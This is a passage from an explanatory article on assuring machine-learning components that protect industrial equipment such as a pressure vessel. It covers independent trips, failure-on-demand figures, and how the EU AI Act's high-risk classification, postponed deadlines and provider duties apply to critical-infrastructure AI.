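The other approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. They object that its supporters often don't realistically assess how serious the harms are and how much confidence is necessary. But they accept that both approaches have merit and that many systems need some of each.

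The strongest argument for assuring machine-learning models is that some guards depend on them. A pressure sensor can detect overpressure, but recognising a person inside a robot's work area or a faint gas cloud on camera may require machine learning. A guard that uses machine learning has the same weakness as the system it is supposed to check. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of detectors and protecting learned guards with simpler ones, but this only reduces the problem.

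Like the switch to the cooling fallback, a simple guard has to act early enough for the worst case, so it would shut the vessel down at 14 bar even on days when the pressure would have peaked at 14.5 and fallen again. A reliable forecast could avoid some of these shutdowns, which are expensive and can create hazards when the plant restarts. But the plant would have to let the forecast delay or prevent a shutdown, and the forecast would then need to be as dependable as the trip.

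Researchers have applied mathematical verification to neural networks for power dispatch, which weakens the claim that nobody can understand a neural network well enough to use it in a safety function. Verification would be valuable for a small network that takes a few pressure and temperature readings as inputs. But a proof relies on correct sensor readings and equations, so it could replace some testing but not the independent trip.

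The case for guards seems stronger for overpressure because the dangerous quantity is easy to measure, the limit is known, and shutting down is usually safe. A plant can still claim limited credit for the AI. IEC 61511 allows at most a tenfold risk reduction for an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard's requirements for safety systems, and a similar limit would be reasonable for a learned model. Thirty independent, representative successes would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, and the conventional layers would then have to provide a 1,000-fold reduction instead of 10,000-fold. Claiming this credit is worthwhile only if the AI has its own sensor and its own way of stopping the feed.

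### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" AI systems. These systems include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified that a safety component is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

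The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, interpret this narrowly. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, limiting the harm or triggering a safe stop. Systems that only inform people or optimise performance don't count, and neither do those used solely for cybersecurity. The draft gives these examples:

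| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Pressure sensing; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning operators of possible outages |
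| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres | Predicting network load |

According to the European Commission, a system is high-risk under this heading only if a member state has identified the organisation using it as a critical entity. The same pressure-monitoring software could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another.

Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. It classifies anomaly detection in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it flags anomalies for an operator to check. The draft excludes the outage-warning system partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning does not account for missed warnings, which are the most serious failure if operators have come to rely on the system.

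The draft also seems narrower than the law. Under the Act's definition, a component whose failure endangers people can qualify as a safety component even if its purpose is not safety. Software that sets chlorine doses to save chemicals might fit that definition, yet the draft excludes systems that only optimise. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version yet. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of 2026.

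The vessel in the example would probably not fall under these rules in a chemical plant, because chemical production is not a listed sector, but a boiler at a critical district-heating company could. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) covers a second route to high-risk classification, for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. These products include pressure equipment, so an AI safety device sold as part of a vessel might be high-risk wherever the vessel is, provided that the equipment needs an outside conformity assessment.

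An independent backup can change whether an AI system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission wants providers to consider whether another system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. A plant that adds a conventional trip may therefore reduce its risk and also take its AI out of the high-risk category. This rewards good engineering as long as the trip is independent of the AI. If the AI and the trip share a sensor, a sensor fault could disable both, yet the legal duties for high-risk systems might not apply.

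### When the duties begin

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union therefore postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI safety components of regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

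AI in machinery is now regulated separately. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the AI Act will not cover a critical-infrastructure system in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. The European Union says the exemption extends to new units of the same type and model. A supplier could sell one unit in November 2027 and install identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. The explanation in the amending regulation does not mention retraining, so it is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant design change.

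### What the law requires and who sets the numbers

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life by identifying foreseeable risks, reducing them and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The Act does not set a maximum probability of failure on demand (PFD) for any of the sectors.

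| Duty | What the provider must show | What the vessel still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The remaining risk is acceptable | A tolerable burst rate, such as 0.00001 a year |
| Accuracy | Accuracy is appropriate, and the instructions state it | A maximum PFD, such as 0.01 |
| Robustness | The system can withstand errors and faults | A list of faults to test and a limit on shared failures |
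| Human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | The time available before the vessel reaches its limit |

The accuracy figure in the instructions may be of little use for a safety calculation because, as in predictive maintenance, a program that never raises an alarm can still score highly. The operator needs to know how many of the dangerous rises the system missed and how many independent rises the tests included.

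Human oversight of a safety function also needs careful design, because a person may not have time to approve each action. The operator should be able to stop the AI, but doing so must leave the conventional trip in service. A single switch that disabled both would let the operator stop the AI but would also remove the protection.

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply. IEC 61508 cannot simply fill that role. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that companies follow it worldwide but that it was not a harmonised standard under any EU product directive. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 also do not specify the tolerable burst rate. The company sets that rate, sometimes within limits set by a national regulator.

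No outside body has to check most of these judgements before a critical-infrastructure system goes on sale. A provider of AI for a waterworks or a heating plant assesses its own system. Among the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the amending regulation mentions only biometric systems as currently needing specially designated assessors.

The AI system's provider usually doesn't know how often a particular vessel will need protection or which sensors the plant's other protection layers use. A probability of failure on demand of 0.01 may be low enough at a plant with two other independent layers but far too high at one whose only other layer shares the AI's sensor. The plant's operator has this information, so it has to do the final calculation. To do that, it needs the provider's test results, including the failures, and not just a statement that the accuracy is appropriate.
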